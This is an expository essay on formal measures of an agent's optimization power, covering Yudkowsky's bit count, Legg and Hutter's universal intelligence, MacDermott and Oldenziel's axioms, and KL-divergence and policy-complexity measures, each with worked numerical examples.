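# Measuring the optimization power of agents: average, worst-case and dominance criteria

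## What must a measure of optimization power specify?

An agent's optimization power is its ability to bring about outcomes that rank high by some goal. The agent may be a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program, and the goal may be anything that sorts outcomes into better and worse. The idea is used in decision theory and the formal theory of agents to compare agents that work in quite different ways. Optimization power is hard to measure because most agents face many goals in many circumstances, and whoever measures it must decide how to combine the results.

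Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) describes a friend driving a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor does not know. The visitor cannot predict which way the car will turn at any junction, yet confidently expects to arrive at the airport, and would expect the same if the trip began at a different house. That confidence depends on the friend wanting the visitor to catch the flight, planning well enough, and knowing the city. Yudkowsky treats knowing the city as a relation between the friend and the city. If the same driver were in a foreign capital without a map, the visitor might well miss the plane. "Good at getting to places" is therefore an incomplete description unless it specifies which places and in which cities.

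### Policies, environments and scores

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, set out the formal version that most later work shares. Agent and environment take turns: the agent sends an action, the environment returns an observation, and so on. A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses each action from what it has seen so far, in general a probability for each action given the whole history. An *environment* is whatever answers the agent's actions with observations and outcomes, possibly by chance. For these measures the agent is its policy. A lookup table and a careful planner that would act alike after every history count as the same agent, and the effort behind the actions drops out. (In *Optimization* (2008) Yudkowsky proposes to measure intelligence by dividing optimization power by the resources used, which makes it a different quantity.)

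Legg and Hutter illustrate the setup with a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, so the policy "always guess 1" earns $0.50 a round on average, and no policy earns more. If each coin instead lands heads 90% of the time, two heads come up in 81% of rounds and one head in 18%. The same policy then earns $0.18 a round, while a player who watches the coins and switches to guessing 2 earns close to $0.81.

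A *goal* ranks outcomes. The ranking would be enough if every action had a certain result, but uncertain results require a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a post by MacDermott and Oldenziel, gives an example with five outcomes, ordered from worst to best. One action gives a 30% chance of the second-worst outcome and a 70% chance of the second-best, while another gives a 40% chance of the worst and a 60% chance of the best. If the steps between neighbouring outcomes are all the same size, the two actions have the same expected utility. Which action is better therefore depends on the sizes of the steps, which a ranking doesn't specify.

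Utility numbers have no natural unit or zero. Doubling them all or adding ten to each leaves every choice the same, and as MacDermott and Oldenziel note, only the ratios of utility differences are meaningful. Comparing several goals therefore requires choosing a scale. Here a *task* is one goal paired with one environment, and a *score* is the expected utility a policy obtains on a task, on a scale from 0 to 1. This common scale commits us to counting the full range of one goal for as much as the full range of another. Keeping the original scales also affects how much each goal counts. Hernández-Orallo (2014) points out in *AI Evaluation* that if results on one problem run from 0 to 1 and on another from 0 to 10,000, the second will dominate any total, though he adds that this need not be wrong if both are in the same unit, such as euros.

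The utility must also specify how to weigh early success against late success. In an example from Legg and Hutter, one agent quickly learns to earn 0.9 in every round. Another explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the totals are 90 and 36. The explorer catches up at round 640 and leads from then on. Which agent is better depends on how many rounds are counted or how steeply future rewards are discounted. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, which builds the preference about timing into the rewards.

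Even with the goal and the environment fixed, a score means little by itself. An average of 0.50 is the best anyone can do with two fair coins, and it would be a poor result in a game where the coins always land heads. A measure needs a baseline or reference point, and there are two natural ones:

- The *default distribution* gives the probabilities of outcomes if the agent did not act. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) counts optimization in bits from a baseline of this kind.
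- The *best attainable score* is the highest that any policy could reach on the task. An agent's *regret* is that figure minus its own score.

Both take work to specify. Another commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* remarks that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. A default distribution can reflect this difference only if someone already knows how likely tacos are in each place, and the commenter suspects that working this out is basically the whole problem.

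That leaves the class of environments and the rule for combining scores. Legg and Hutter take every computable environment and average over them with unequal weights, a measure they call universal intelligence. Most evaluations use something much smaller. Either way, as Hernández-Orallo observes, a set of problems and a way of scoring each one do not determine how to aggregate the results. With scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ on $n$ tasks, and weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ that sum to 1, he lists these as the most common choices:

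$$\text{average: } \sum_i w_i s_i \qquad \text{worst case: } \min_i s_i \qquad \text{best case: } \max_i s_i$$

Hernández-Orallo warns that researchers who choose the problems for testing their own method can end up measuring something close to its best case, which few people would defend as a measure of an agent.

### Runs, environments and goals

A measure of optimization power can take an average or a minimum in three places, and readers can easily lose track of which one a given number comes from.

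An agent's results on a single task can vary from run to run because of chance in the environment or in its policy. The score is an expected value, so it averages over this variation. A score of 0.70 may belong to an agent that scores 0.70 every time, or to one that scores 1 in 70% of runs and 0 in the rest. If the utility function is right, the two are equally good, but they differ a lot in *reliability*, which depends on how often and by how much an agent falls short of a required score under stated conditions. If the required score is 0.60, the first agent meets it in every run, while the second falls short by the full 0.60 in 30% of runs and has less than a 3% chance of getting through ten independent runs without a failure.

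**Environments.** The goal stays fixed while the surroundings change, as when the friend drives to the airport in different cities. Averaging over cities requires an estimate of how often each will come up. Taking the minimum requires only a list of cities, but the result can be very sensitive to which cities are included.

**Goals.** Here the environment stays fixed and the goal varies. Two papers on the power of people, rather than the scores of agents, handle the variation in goals as a separate step. One of them, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), first computes the probability that a person attains each possible goal, averaging over what other people might want and do, and then combines the results across goals. Someone who can choose any of $k$ different goals and be certain to attain it has $\log_2 k$ bits of power.

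*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes axioms for the combining step, one of which, "reliability preference", conflicts with the worst-case criterion. Under this axiom, power increases when capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. Suppose one person could attain either of two goals, with probabilities 60% and 40%, while another is certain of attaining one and has no chance at the other. The average is 50% for both. The second person has more power under the axiom, but the first has more when power is measured by the minimum, by 40% to 0%. Both rankings seem defensible. One dependable option is worth having if people pick their own goals, but having no chance at the other goal matters a great deal if somebody else assigns the goal.

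### Three agents on four tasks

Take three agents, A, B and C, with invented scores on four tasks, T1 to T4.

| | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | Equal-weight mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.725 | 0.10 |
| Agent B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.675 | 0.60 |
| Agent C | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.625 | 0.55 |
| Best attainable | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.65 | | |

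The *average criterion* ranks agents by their weighted mean score over tasks, where the *weighting* is a probability distribution over the tasks. With equal weights, A comes first, then B, then C. The *worst-case criterion* ranks agents by their lowest score over a stated class of tasks. On the same four tasks, it puts B first, C second and A last.

*Dominance* needs no weights. One agent dominates another if it scores at least as well on every task and better on at least one; *strict dominance* requires a better score on every task. B dominates C because it scores better on T1, T2 and T4 and ties on T3, but the tie means the dominance is not strict. A scores better than B on T1, T2 and T3 but worse on T4, so neither dominates the other. The same is true of A and C.

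The bottom row shows that no policy can score above 0.65 on T4, so B's score of 0.60 leaves a regret of only 0.05, while A's regret is 0.55. On T3, A has the best attainable score.

The scores can also show what happens when the minimum applies at one level only. Suppose T1 and T2 pair one goal with two environments, and T3 and T4 pair another goal with the same two. There are then four ways to boil A's four scores down to one:

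| Over environments | Over goals | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Mean | 0.725 | 0.675 |
| Mean | Minimum | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Minimum | Mean | 0.525 | 0.65 |
| Minimum | Minimum | 0.10 | 0.60 |

B overtakes A when a minimum is used at either level. These comparisons all assume that scores are averaged over runs. If A's 0.95 on T1 means complete success in 95% of runs and complete failure in the rest, its worst run on T1 scores 0, which neither table shows.

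### Traps

A *trap* is an environment in which one early action can permanently limit the agent to a low score. The coin game is not a trap, because a player who guesses wrong loses only one round and learns something. The drive to the airport may be one, if a wrong turn leads onto a motorway that the driver can't leave in time to catch the flight.

In a minimal version, an agent chooses between two doors. The left door fixes the score at 0.10, and the right door allows 0.65. A mirror-image environment swaps the doors, and the agent can't tell which environment it is in. A policy that goes left with probability $p$ scores $0.10p + 0.65(1-p)$ in the original and $0.65p + 0.10(1-p)$ in the mirror image. The two scores always sum to 0.75, so the lower one is at most 0.375, which a policy reaches only by choosing each door with equal probability. Yet the best attainable score in each environment,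 taken separately, is 0.65. Best attainable scores describe what a policy suited to that one environment could do, and there may be no single policy that reaches them all.

Traps also undermine the usual argument for exploration. The explorer in Legg and Hutter's example gave up reward for 80 rounds and had earned it back by round 640, but an agent caught in a trap can't recover what it lost. A's 0.10 on T4 could result from a habit of trying things out that is harmless on T1, T2 and T3.

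### Having a goal and reaching it

How well a system attains a goal is separate from how far it has that goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines the second in terms of prediction. Behaviour is directed at a utility function to the extent that assuming the system optimizes that function, at some level of competence, predicts the behaviour better than assuming pure chance. In the paper's example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has a goal-directedness of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2, the maximum for one choice between two options), one that goes towards it 80% of the time has 0.19, and one that moves at random has 0.

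A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0, lower than the random mouse's 0.50, but its goal-directedness is again 0.69 because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could add a minus sign in such cases, but they leave it off for simplicity.

Definitions of goal-directedness that compare a system's behaviour with optimal behaviour have trouble with goals the system cannot affect. If the goal is to get cheese and no action makes that more likely, every policy is optimal, and *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that wandering at random then looks the same as pursuing the cheese. The measure proposed by MacDermott and colleagues gives 0 whenever the system has no causal influence on the utility. The problem is milder for optimization power, because all agents get the same score on such a task,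 so the task doesn't distinguish them.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) instead compares what an agent achieves with what it could achieve if it made full use of its own capabilities. In one test, agents build towers from blocks. An agent that measures the blocks badly will not build the best tower, but it can still count as fully goal-directed if it does its best with the measurements it has. By that standard, A might be fully goal-directed on T4 if 0.10 is the most its abilities allow.

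## How is optimization counted in bits when the goal is known?

Suppose an observer knows an agent's goal and can put every outcome in order from worst to best. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* then measures how small a target the agent has hit. Add up the default probabilities of all outcomes at least as good as the one the agent achieved. The measure is the number of times one would have to halve 1 to get down to that sum. If $p$ is the default distribution and $x$ is the outcome,

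$$OP(x) = -\log_2 \sum_{y \succeq x} p(y)$$

With eight equally likely outcomes, the best scores 3 bits, the second best 2, the fourth best 1 and the worst 0. A one-in-a-million result scores 19.9 bits. Yudkowsky takes a logarithm because real achievements are often very improbable by default. For example, it would take far more than a trillion random shufflings of a book's letters to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's. The logarithm also lets bits from unrelated achievements be added. An agent that lands in the top quarter on one problem and the top eighth on another, unrelated problem gets 2 + 3 = 5 bits, because the default chance of doing both is 1/32.

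Yudkowsky also treats a result worth many bits as evidence of an optimizer, because the number measures how surprising the result would be without one. A commenter on the essay objects that this repeats a well-known mistake with p-values. If every optimizer that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though the probability of doing that well without one is only 1/1024. The objection seems right, but it concerns detecting an agent, and here we already know the agent is present.

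Stuart Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) points out that bits measure how hard a solution is to find, which can be very different from how good it is. An AI's plan might be ten thousand bits harder to find than the best human plan but only slightly better, and Armstrong doesn't think we should fear such an AI. A commenter attributes this difference to the problem being solved rather than to a flaw in the measure. If half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, one bit is enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. Even so, anyone who cares about how good a solution is still has to look at its score.

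### From outcomes to actions

Few actions guarantee a particular outcome, so *Towards Measures of Optimisation* defines an action's optimization power as the expected value $\sum_x p_a(x)\,OP(x)$, where $p_a(x)$ is the probability that action $a$ gives outcome $x$. This obvious extension of the measure has some odd consequences.

One of them concerns reliability. Suppose an agent hits a 1-in-$2^{20}$ target (about one in a million) half of the time and gets the worst possible outcome the other half. Each hit counts as 20 bits and each miss as 0, so it averages 10 bits. A steadier agent always gets an outcome in the best 1 in 512, which counts as 9 bits. The erratic agent ranks higher on expected bits, and would still tie if it failed 55% of the time. But if the job only requires a result in the best 1 in 512, the erratic agent fails in half of all runs, while the steady one always succeeds.

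The result depends on whether we average or take the logarithm first. If we average the default probabilities first, the erratic agent's average is almost exactly 1/2, or about 1 bit, while the steady agent still has 9 bits. The idea of hitting a small target doesn't determine which order to use.

A counterexample from MacDermott and Oldenziel specifies the utilities, so the erratic agent's lead can't be justified by supposing that the rarer target is valuable enough. Three outcomes, equally likely by default, have utilities 0, 3 and 4. Action $a$ always gives the middle outcome, while action $b$ gives the worst or the best with equal probability.

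| | Worst (0) | Middle (3) | Best (4) | Expected utility | Expected bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2.33 | 0.723 |
| Action $a$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.585 |
| Action $b$ | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 2 | 0.792 |

The middle outcome is worth $-\log_2(2/3) = 0.585$ bits, and the best outcome, which $b$ gets half the time, is worth $-\log_2(1/3) = 1.585$. So $b$ averages more bits than $a$, although its expected utility is a third lower. Bits also misrank both actions against the default of doing nothing, since $a$ has higher expected utility than the default but fewer bits, and $b$ has lower expected utility but more bits.

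Even the default gets some bits, which may seem strange. Alex Altair discusses this in *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), where he calls the same quantity absolute optimization. A randomly chosen state has an even chance of ranking in the top half, which is worth at least one bit, and Altair is not entirely sure how to feel about that. He prefers *relative optimization*, the difference in bits between the state a system ends in and the state it started from. This gives a sensible zero point, but it doesn't help with the example above, because subtracting the same number from every row doesn't change their order.

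### What an ordering leaves out

Counting bits this way is a problem because it uses only the order of the outcomes. Armstrong's readers discuss a trader who might want to maximize either dollars or the logarithm of dollars. Both goals rank sure amounts identically, so every outcome gets the same number of bits under either, but they can rank gambles differently. An even chance of \$10 or \$1,000 is worth \$505 on average, so a trader maximizing dollars would prefer it to a sure \$200, while one maximizing the logarithm would prefer the sure \$200.

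Suppose one agent gets the best outcome half the time and the third best otherwise, while another gets the second best 99% of the time and the fourth best 1% of the time. If we only know the order of the outcomes, we can compare quantiles such as the minimum, the median or the 10th percentile, but not expected values or tail averages (means over the worst results), which require numerical values. The first agent has the better minimum (third best against fourth best), but the second has the better 10th percentile (second best against third best). The same difficulty arises in judging how well a process did overall when it passes through many states over time.

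Turning ranks into bits does supply numbers, but they depend on the default distribution. If these four outcomes are equally likely by default, the first agent averages 1.21 bits and the second 0.99. If the default probabilities, from best to worst, are instead 30%, 10%, 50% and 10%, the first agent averages 0.94 bits and the second 1.31, even though the agents and the goal are the same. Expected bits are in effect the expected value of a utility function that the default distribution determines. How much better the best outcome is than the second best depends on how rare each would have been by default.

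Altair answers that optimization and agency are separate subjects. In his *Introduction*, a system optimizes when its state moves up an ordering, as when a probe rolls to the bottom of a crater, and nothing needs to specify how much better one state is than another. Utility functions are for agents, which choose between uncertain outcomes. This seems reasonable for the deterministic systems he studies, but the objection largely stands for agents, because their policies and environments usually involve chance.

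### Attempts to put the utilities back

If utilities are needed, one could try to include them in the bit count. Several proposals do this, but some have difficulty because utilities have no natural unit or zero.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* first tries replacing probability with utility. Yudkowsky's measure uses the share of default probability on outcomes at least as good as $x$. The new version uses the share of default expected utility from those outcomes, counting utility upwards from the worst outcome. Doubling or shifting the utilities leaves it unchanged. It still fails on the three-outcome example. The middle and best outcomes together account for all the default expected utility, so the middle outcome now gets 0 bits, while $b$ gets 0.40.

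This version also depends on how bad the worst outcome is, even if that outcome never happens. Adding an outcome with utility −1,000 and zero probability to the example raises the best outcome from 0.81 bits to 1.58. The post says that such an imaginary disaster can make the measure arbitrarily low. By the post's own definition, though, the measure approaches Yudkowsky's, because all the real outcomes look about equally good next to a large enough disaster. Either way, a measure should not depend on an outcome that neither the agent nor the default could bring about.

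John Wentworth, who also writes on the theory of agents, converts the utility function itself into a probability distribution. Each outcome gets a probability proportional to $2^{u(x)}$, so that better outcomes are more probable. Maximizing expected utility is then the same as minimizing the number of bits needed, on average, to describe what happens using a code designed for that distribution. For an action $a$ this number is

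$$-\sum_x p_a(x)\log_2 \frac{2^{u(x)}}{Z} = \log_2 Z - \sum_x p_a(x)\,u(x)$$

where $Z$ is the sum of $2^{u(x)}$ over all outcomes. Since $Z$ is the same for every action, saving one bit means gaining exactly one unit of utility, and doubling the utilities doubles the difference in bits between any two actions. As MacDermott and Oldenziel point out, this restates expected utility in other words. A commenter suggests that the scale might be real for systems that choose better options with higher probability, without always choosing the best, since it would then show how much a difference in utility affects the choice. That leaves the question of how to find the scale for a given system.

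Before his work on orderings, Altair tried dividing the rate of change of expected utility by the size of expected utility. For a single action, the equivalent is the gain over the default divided by the absolute value of the default's expected utility. In the three-outcome example, $a$ scores $0.67/2.33 = 0.29$. Doubling the utilities doesn't change this score, but adding ten to each reduces it to 0.05, even though the preferences are the same.

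Another suggestion from the comments is to measure, in bits, how often the default would achieve at least the action's expected utility. If utility is normally distributed under the default and the action's expected utility is one standard deviation above the mean, this happens 16% of the time, which gives about 2.7 bits. The measure is very coarse when there are only a few outcomes. In the three-outcome example, $a$, $b$ and the default all get 0.585 bits because the default never produces a utility between 0 and 3.

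### Six conditions

Trying out formulas one at a time doesn't show whether a better one exists. In a follow-up to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, MacDermott and Oldenziel instead write down what a measure should satisfy. It takes a default distribution $p$, an action's distribution $p_a$ and a utility function $u$, and returns a number, possibly infinite. They state six formal conditions:

1. **Continuity.** Small changes in the probabilities or utilities make only small changes in the measure.
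2. **Invariance under positive scaling.** Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number changes nothing.
3. **Invariance under translation.** Adding the same number to all utilities changes nothing.
4. **Zero for unchanged expected utility.** An action whose expected utility equals the default's scores 0.
5. **Strict monotonicity.** Higher expected utility always means a higher score.
6. **Convex-linearity.** A policy that picks action $a$ with probability $\lambda$ and action $b$ otherwise scores $\lambda$ times $a$'s score plus $1-\lambda$ times $b$'s.

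Expected bits satisfy convex-linearity and both kinds of invariance, but fail the other three: strict monotonicity, the zero condition and continuity. The counterexample shows the first two failures. Continuity fails because of ties. If the middle outcome's utility rises from 3 towards 4, the best outcome stays at 1.585 bits until the two utilities are equal, when it drops to 0.585.

Some measures do satisfy all six, and they turn out to have a very restricted form. The argument goes as follows.

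Any action's distribution is a mixture of sure outcomes, so convex-linearity requires its score to be the same mixture of those outcomes' scores. An action's score is therefore the expected value of a function $v$ that gives each outcome a number. This function may depend on the default and the goal, but not on the action. The two invariance conditions guarantee that $v$ depends on $u$ only through the preferences $u$ represents, not through the units chosen for $u$.

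Strict monotonicity says that the expected value of $v$ must rank all actions exactly as the expected value of $u$ does. By the uniqueness part of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the standard result on utility functions, two functions that rank all gambles identically can differ only in their unit and zero. So $v = \alpha u + \beta$ for some positive $\alpha$. The default must score 0, which fixes $\beta$, and what is left is

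$$OP(p, p_a, u) = \alpha\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{p_a}[u] - \mathbb{E}_p[u]\big)$$

Continuity only requires $\alpha$ to vary smoothly with the default and the goal.

A measure of this kind is the gain in expected utility over the default, divided by some unit. If the unit is the distance between the worst and best outcomes, the measure is the agent's score on the 0-to-1 scale minus the default's score. In the three-outcome example, that gives 0.17 for $a$ and −0.08 for $b$. A commenter on the first post suggests using the standard deviation of utility under the default instead, which gives 0.39 and −0.20. This works as long as the outcome under the default is uncertain.

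This is an impossibility result only if we add a seventh, informal condition, that the measure be "interesting and not weird". MacDermott and Oldenziel hoped for something that would do for optimization what Shannon's measure did for information, and a rescaled expected utility doesn't offer much that is new. They regard the result as only moderately strong evidence against finding anything better under the six conditions, because some clever choice of $\alpha$ might still be illuminating. The choice of $\alpha$ doesn't affect which agent ranks higher on a single task, but it matters when averaging over many environments, because $\alpha$ then acts as an extra weight on each task.

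The conditions are open to dispute. A commenter on the follow-up compares taking a menial job with robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it. If the job pays more, strict monotonicity gives it more optimization power, even though the robbery is harder to pull off. The reply is that a measure might reasonably credit only useful optimization, and someone who neither enjoys robbery nor makes much money from it has not achieved anything very impressive by their own goals. Armstrong's distinction between difficulty and value applies again here, because Yudkowsky's bits measure difficulty and the six conditions allow only measures of value.

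### The least disturbance that would do as well

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, suggested a measure that gives up only convex-linearity. It begins with the amount by which an action changes the probabilities of outcomes, whether for better or worse. The usual way to measure this is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log_2 \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

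which is zero when $q$ equals the default $p$ and grows as they move apart. An action's optimization power is then the smallest divergence from the default among all distributions whose expected utility is at least as high as the action's:

$$OP(p, p_a, u) = \min_{q:\ \mathbb{E}_q[u]\, \ge\, \mathbb{E}_{p_a}[u]} D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The measure counts only as much divergence from the default as is needed to match the action's expected utility. In the three-outcome example, action $a$ has infinite divergence because it rules out two outcomes that each have probability 1/3 under the default. But the distribution (1/6, 1/3, 1/2) also has an expected utility of 3, and it is only 0.14 bits from the default, so $a$ gets 0.14 bits.

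This formula gives 0 to every action that makes things worse. For those actions, MacDermott and Oldenziel subtract the least disturbance needed to move from the action's distribution to one as good as the default. For $b$ that means moving from (1/2, 0, 1/2) to (5/12, 0, 7/12), a disturbance of 0.02 bits, so $b$ scores −0.02. The actions are now in the right order, with the default between them at 0.

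The biggest difference from expected bits is in the treatment of rare failures. If a task can only succeed or fail, and success has a default probability of 1/4, then success is worth 2 bits on Yudkowsky's measure.

| Agent's success rate | Yudkowsky's expected bits | Garrabrant's measure | Same, with the divergence reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.98 | 4.2 | 1.90 |
| 0.999 | 1.998 | 6.7 | 1.99 |
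| 1 | 2 | infinite | 2 |

Each further tenfold cut in the failure rate adds about 2.5 bits to Garrabrant's measure and almost nothing to expected bits. This might appeal to someone who wants to reward reliability. However, Garrabrant's measure gives infinite credit for certain success even on an easy task, such as one with a default success rate of 90%.

The infinity comes from the direction of the divergence, since $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is infinite whenever $q$ assigns zero probability to an outcome that is possible under $p$. Swapping the two distributions, as in the last column, gives certain success 2 bits, the same as Yudkowsky's measure, and removes both the infinity and the large reward for eliminating rare failures. The choice between the two directions depends on how much the last few failures should count. MacDermott and Oldenziel mention that other notions of disturbance are possible.

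Garrabrant's measure would also be hard to estimate from test runs. An agent that succeeds in 100 out of 100 runs could still have a true failure rate as high as 3%. The measure would be 3.0 bits at that rate and infinite if the agent never fails, so the test runs wouldn't determine its score precisely. Over the same range of failure rates, expected bits would lie between 1.94 and 2.

Dropping convex-linearity also means, in practice, that individual runs can't be scored separately. Expected bits are an average of per-run scores, whereas Garrabrant's measure applies only to the whole distribution of outcomes. MacDermott and Oldenziel compare this to having entropy without the information content of individual messages. How serious this loss is depends on how much one wants the analogy with information theory.

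### Which default?

All of these measures need a default distribution, and there is a long-running disagreement about whether it can be specified in a principled way.

The default probabilities must reflect what would have happened without the agent, so it isn't enough to count outcomes and treat them as equally likely. Suppose an agent's printer can produce any number of up to ten digits, and the agent wants the number to be as small as possible. If it prints 0, counting outcomes gives it 33 bits. With a twenty-digit printer, it gets 66 bits for the same easy choice. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives a more extreme example, in which the laws of physics hold in one listed outcome and break in different ways in a huge number of others. Anyone who prefers the first outcome then looks like an extremely powerful optimizer.

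One example in the same discussion is a robot that tidies rooms. Its builder puts the chance that the room would be tidy without it at 1 in 2,048, so when the robot tidies the room, it is credited with 11 bits of optimization. An objector finds it odd that the figure depends on somebody's beliefs. Someone who knew exactly how the robot worked would not be surprised by the tidy room, so on this view more knowledge would make the robot less of an optimizer, and someone who knew everything would not count anything as an optimizer.

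The relevant beliefs are about the room without the robot. Knowing how the robot works doesn't change them, and becoming more certain that the room would stay untidy raises the number of bits. Anyone who prefers to avoid hypotheticals can run a controlled experiment by setting up the same messy room twice, putting the robot in one of them, and comparing the results.

I think this reply works for the robot, but the experiment can only give a lower bound. The empty room would presumably stay untidy in every trial. A thousand such trials would show only that the default probability is probably below 0.3%, which corresponds to at least 8.4 bits. The exact figure of 11 still depends on the builder's judgment.

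Removing the agent is harder when it is less separate from its surroundings than a robot is from a room. In the earlier example of the friend driving to the airport, drawing turns at random from the visitor's beliefs won't produce a baseline, because the visitor believes the car will reach the airport whichever way it turns. To get a baseline, the visitor has to forget that the driver is competent while remembering everything else about the city, which requires knowing the boundary between the driver and the city. The method therefore works as a check on an agent someone has already identified, but is less useful for finding one.

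"No agent" is also only one of several possible baselines. Another is an agent that chooses at random among its own options. Neither a surgeon who leaves the room nor one who moves the scalpel at random is optimizing, but the patient does much worse in the second case, so the same successful operation counts for more bits when compared with random action. Under the random baseline, a prisoner no longer scores low just for being in a cell, because the random alternative is in the cell too. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether one wants to measure skill or actual influence over outcomes.

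Yudkowsky says people shift the baseline without noticing. A solution that seems obvious to a human doesn't seem improbable, even if a chimpanzee or a random process would be very unlikely to find it. So people often call a solution impressive when a competent person would be unlikely to find it. He thinks this explains some claims that AI had made no progress, because the machines of 2008 could do things that random noise could not but still fell short of what people found obvious.

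Altair accepts that the choice depends on what one wants to measure. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, a rocket carries samples back to Earth from a distant planet. An observer who knows nothing might treat every position in the space containing both planets as equally likely, while one who knows how much fuel the rocket has might consider only outcomes that release that much energy. The safe arrival counts for fewer bits when the observer assumes more.

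A second piece, *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023), suggests averaging the relative optimization that follows from many starting conditions and crediting a system only with the difference from that average. It would reserve "optimization power" for bits per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics. Altair also suggests testing robustness by disturbing the starting state. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that evolve by simple rules, one could take a pattern that keeps producing small moving shapes, flip one cell, run it for 1,000 steps and see how many shapes remain. Doing this for every cell would show whether the pattern tends to fail completely or gradually. He had not run the experiment.

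If two agents face the same task, any measure that satisfies strict monotonicity ranks them by expected utility, whatever the default is. The default still affects the size of the gap between them and whether either agent counts as doing positive work. With expected bits, changing the default can also reverse the ranking, as it did in the example with four outcomes.

### Counting policies instead of outcomes

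None of the measures so far accounts for how hard it is to work out what to do. Suppose one button brings about the best possible world and another delivers a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, yet the bits could differ enormously. A commenter on Armstrong's post gives a computational version, in which one agent must find a number that solves a simple equation and another must find values that make a complicated logical formula true. No known method solves the second kind of problem quickly in every case. The two problems can be set up so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either. Solving them then counts for the same number of bits, although the first takes a pocket calculator and the second may take more computing time than anyone has. *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) similarly criticizes the discussion for ignoring computational complexity, the well-developed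 theory of how much computation a problem requires.

Yudkowsky anticipates this objection and separates power from effort. He leaves the structure of the search out of the measure because what is difficult for one mind may be trivial for another. His essay also mentions that when the utility function is known, one could compare plans instead of outcomes and ask how improbably good a plan is among all possible plans.

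Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, has proposed a measure along these lines. It looks at all the policies that would do at least as well as the agent and finds how complex the simplest of them is. Complexity here means roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the policy. A policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least $g$ if there are some goal $U$ and some beliefs about the environment such that every policy $\pi'$ with at least as high an expected utility satisfies

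$$C(\pi') \ \ge\ C(U) + C(\text{beliefs}) + g$$

where $C$ stands for complexity. (Kosoy measures the complexity of the beliefs by their KL divergence from a standard starting point that favours simple hypotheses.)

For example, suppose the goal takes 100 bits to describe, the beliefs take 50, and the shortest program that does as well as the agent takes 450. Then the agent has 450 − 100 − 50 = 300 bits. For any policy, one can invent a goal that rewards doing exactly what that policy does. Subtracting the goal's complexity keeps this from inflating $g$. Describing such a goal takes about as many bits as describing the policy, so $g$ comes out near zero.

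If the goal and the beliefs are fixed, the subtracted terms are the same for every agent, and Kosoy notes that what remains is essentially Yudkowsky's measure with policies in place of outcomes. The baseline is now a program written at random, one bit at a time, so a given program of length $n$ has probability $2^{-n}$. This deals with two of the earlier problems, because the measure can handle gambles by comparing the expected utility of policies, and the baseline no longer requires imagining the world without the agent. An agent with higher expected utility never scores below one with lower expected utility, though the two may tie if the same simple program outperforms both.

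Program length alone doesn't capture the difference between the sum and the logical formula, because a very short program can eventually solve the formula by trying every possible answer in turn. Kosoy's bounded version therefore also counts computing time and memory, on a logarithmic scale, so that searching through all strings of $n$ bits adds about as much to the total as writing $n$ bits of the answer into the program. The user has to choose how much weight to give each resource. The version that counts only program length avoids that choice, but no general procedure can find the shortest program that does a given job, so the exact figure usually can't be computed.

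## What does an average over all environments and goals measure?

Counting bits works for one known goal in one environment. Legg and Hutter wanted a single number for how well an agent does at anything. Their universal intelligence is a weighted sum of the scores that a policy $\pi$ obtains in all the environments a computer could simulate:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

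Here $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the policy's score in environment $\mu$, which is its expected total reward there. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print zeros in a loop. A string recording a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string will reproduce it.

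A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Theorists fix the language by choosing a *universal Turing machine*, an idealized computer that can run any program, including one that imitates another computer. In Legg and Hutter's measure, this choice gives every environment a definite weight, which halves with each extra bit of description. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts as much as 1,024 environments that take 20 bits. The weights don't add up to 1, but dividing by their total would turn $\Upsilon$ into an ordinary weighted mean without changing how any two agents rank.

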